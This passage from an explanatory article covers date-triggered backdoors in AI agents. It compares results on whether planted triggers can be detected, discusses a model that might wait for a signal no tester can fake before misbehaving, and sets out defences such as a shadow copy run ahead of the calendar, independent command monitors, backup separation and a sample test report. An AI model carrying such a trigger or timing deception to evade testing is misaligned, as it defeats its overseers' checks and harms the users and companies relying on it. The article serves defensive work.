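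The third step is less reassuring than it seems, because a tester before release has no examples of known triggers. Kaneko acknowledges that his result is about reconstructing a rule from such examples, and that an attacker can make them hard to get. He tried replacing them with guesses from an existing search method that was given the payload. When the trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear together, this worked for up to eight strings, with some extra examples, but mostly failed at ten.

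An attacker could probably use ordinary fine-tuning to plant a trigger that combines a four-word phrase with a date, because the rule is easy to learn. A date sweep would still miss this trigger, even though it uses no cryptography. Kaneko's result becomes useful after the first incident, when investigators have logs of triggered requests and can train a model to work out the condition.

| Result | What the attacker controls | What the tester has | Does it apply to a fine-tuned language model? |
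|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | The model itself, to add a checker | Inputs and outputs | Only if somebody also adds a checker |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random numbers | Random numbers used in training | All weights and training data | No |
| Choudhary and colleagues | The final layers' weights | All weights | No, the proof is for image classifiers |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Random numbers in the first layer | All weights and unlimited computing | No |
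| Kaneko | Labels of the training examples | All weights and labelled triggers | Yes, if the examples were the only way in |

The condition in the last row matters to anyone who downloads a model, because the supplier may have edited the weights directly as well as trained them. Kaneko notes that Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic checks into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Khilar likewise treats the impossibility proofs as valid for attackers who construct the weights, and Kaneko's reply as valid for attackers who must fine-tune. Anyone downloading a model needs a reliable training record to know whether the proofs or the reply applies to it.

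### A model that waits of its own accord

A model could also delay misbehaving without an attacker's involvement, but only if several conditions held at once. It would need an aim that extends beyond the current conversation, or it would have nothing to wait for. It would also have to recognise that behaving badly in training could get it changed. *Deceptive Alignment*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, describes how a model might learn that training will modify it if it scores poorly. Separate conversations usually share no memory, so the model would have to reach the same decision in each one. It would also need to recognise when it was safe for it to misbehave.

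A date is weak evidence that misbehaviour would be safe for the model, because any tester can type one. Gemini 3 mistook the true date for part of a test, and a model waiting to misbehave would miss its chance if it made the same mistake. A more careful model might wait for something no tester could fake. The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training* raises the factorisation of RSA-2048 as a possible signal. But a model that demanded such strong proof might never act while it was in service. Misbehaving after release is not safe for the model either, because its developer can still retrain or withdraw it.

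How likely all this is remains a matter of judgement. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, argues that a model will probably understand what its developers want before it develops long-term aims, and would then have no reason to deceive them. His figure is an estimate. Models often recognise tests, and planted behaviour can survive safety training, but there is much less evidence that a model would develop a lasting aim by itself and wait to act on it. Matsuoka's review found no released model that had waited for a date before acting.

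If such a model existed, a date sweep would be a poor way to find it. Protection would have to come mainly from measures that work regardless of the trigger.

### Running a copy ahead of the calendar

The company with the email assistant could run a second copy of it two weeks ahead of the real date. Each day the copy receives a sample of that day's real requests, with every date moved forward by 14 days. Its tools act only on copied data, and a log records what it tries to do. If a payload starts on 14 August 2031, the copy should reveal it on 31 July.

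This covers far more kinds of task than a sweep before release. Suppose the payload appears in responses to half the requests of one kind, which makes up 1% of all requests. Five prompts on the trigger date have a 2.5% chance of exposing it, while 1,000 copied requests have a 99.3% chance. Dating the requests further ahead would leave more time to respond, but they would fit their new dates less well, since people write different emails in mid-December than at New Year.

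Testing a copy of the system with altered dates would miss a secret phrase that the attacker sends only on the trigger date, a payload that responds to that day's news, and a model that notices the altered dates. A trigger condition that is already true would affect the copy and the live system alike, so comparing the two would not reveal it.

### Limiting what a triggered model can do

Checking each command before it runs doesn't require knowing the trigger, and the monitor in the SilentCall study caught nearly every upload. Matsuoka argues that such checks should be independent of the agent, and that the agent must not be able to change the rules or grant itself permissions. An agent without permission to delete protected files can't delete them on any date, and a model on an isolated network can't send anything outside it.

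He also warns that many copies of the same agent can fail together. This is a particular danger when the trigger is only a date, because every copy can activate within a day without anyone sending a signal. If the agents can also alter the backups, the company may have nothing to restore, so backups need separate credentials that no agent holds.

These controls miss harm done through permitted actions. An assistant that writes code or advises patients can do its job badly without running a forbidden command. A judge model built from the same weights as the agent might share its backdoor.

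### Retesting

Each update to the weights, chat template, tools or stored memories needs a new test. A short test could cover the current date, one date in each later year and the next few dates on the tester's list. A fuller test makes sense a few weeks before a date when failure would be especially harmful, such as a tax deadline or an election. By then the tester also has news and documents that did not exist at release.

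Retesting has the same gaps as the original test. It also depends on knowing that something has changed, and a provider may not tell a company that uses a model through its servers.

### A plan for the day itself

Even after years of repairs, US agencies prepared for the year 2000 as though some faults had survived. GAO's *Y2K Computing Challenge* (1999), a guide to the last days of 1999 and the first days of 2000, divided the work into four phases. They transfer fairly directly to an organisation that relies on AI agents:

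1. *Initiation.* GAO wanted a working group that reported to senior managers. For agents, somebody must have the authority to switch them off at night or during a holiday.
2. *Risk assessment, planning and preparation.* Agencies decided which systems would keep running, stand idle or shut down. They also planned staffing and checked that suppliers would be available. A company could pause any agent it can spare for a day and arrange for people, or a model from another supplier, to do the essential work.
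3. *Rehearsal.* GAO advised agencies to practise, including with the power and telephones out. A company should actually switch its agents off once, to find out what stops working.
4. *Execution, monitoring, responding and reporting.* Staff backed up critical files before midnight. Afterwards they tested equipment first, then network connections, then whole systems with live data.

GAO also told agencies to set thresholds in advance, so that emergency teams would take over without further debate if a problem lasted longer than a set time and did more than a set amount of damage. For an AI agent, one unexplained upload of credentials could be enough to stop every copy, while a rise in refusals might only call for an investigation. If agents use the local date, an organisation with offices around the world gets some warning, because a behaviour triggered by the new year would appear in Auckland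 18 hours before New York.

This plan works less well against a hidden trigger because nobody knows its date in advance, as they did with the start of 2000. A company can have staff on watch at new year and on leap day, but not every day for ten years. It can still keep the backups, thresholds and off switch ready all year. GAO also warned that faults might surface days or months after the rollover. A quiet payload, such as slightly less secure code, could go unnoticed even on a closely watched day.

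### A test report

A few lines are enough to tell a buyer what a date test covered. This one is for an imaginary invoicing assistant:

- **System:** version 4.1, with hashes of the weights, template, tools and memory taken on 30 November 2026. The report lapses if any of them changes.
- **Dates:** every day from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2036.
- **Formats:** 2027-03-01 in the system prompt, with matching emails and file timestamps. Three other formats on 400 listed dates.
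- **Prompts per date:** five different invoicing requests, and 299 on the release date, 1 March 2027.
- **Payloads looked for:** uploads to unknown addresses, deleted files, altered bank details and commands unrelated to the request.
- **Result:** none found. The 95% upper limit is 45% of requests on any one ordinary day and 1% on the release date, for requests like those tested.
- **Not tested:** secret phrases, particular customers' names, news from after November 2026, conversations longer than a day, and whether the model recognised the test without mentioning it.

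A supplier may want to report the much lower average for the whole decade instead of the 45%, so a buyer should ask for the daily figure. The last line lists what the buyer should add to the test, starting with the names of their own customers.
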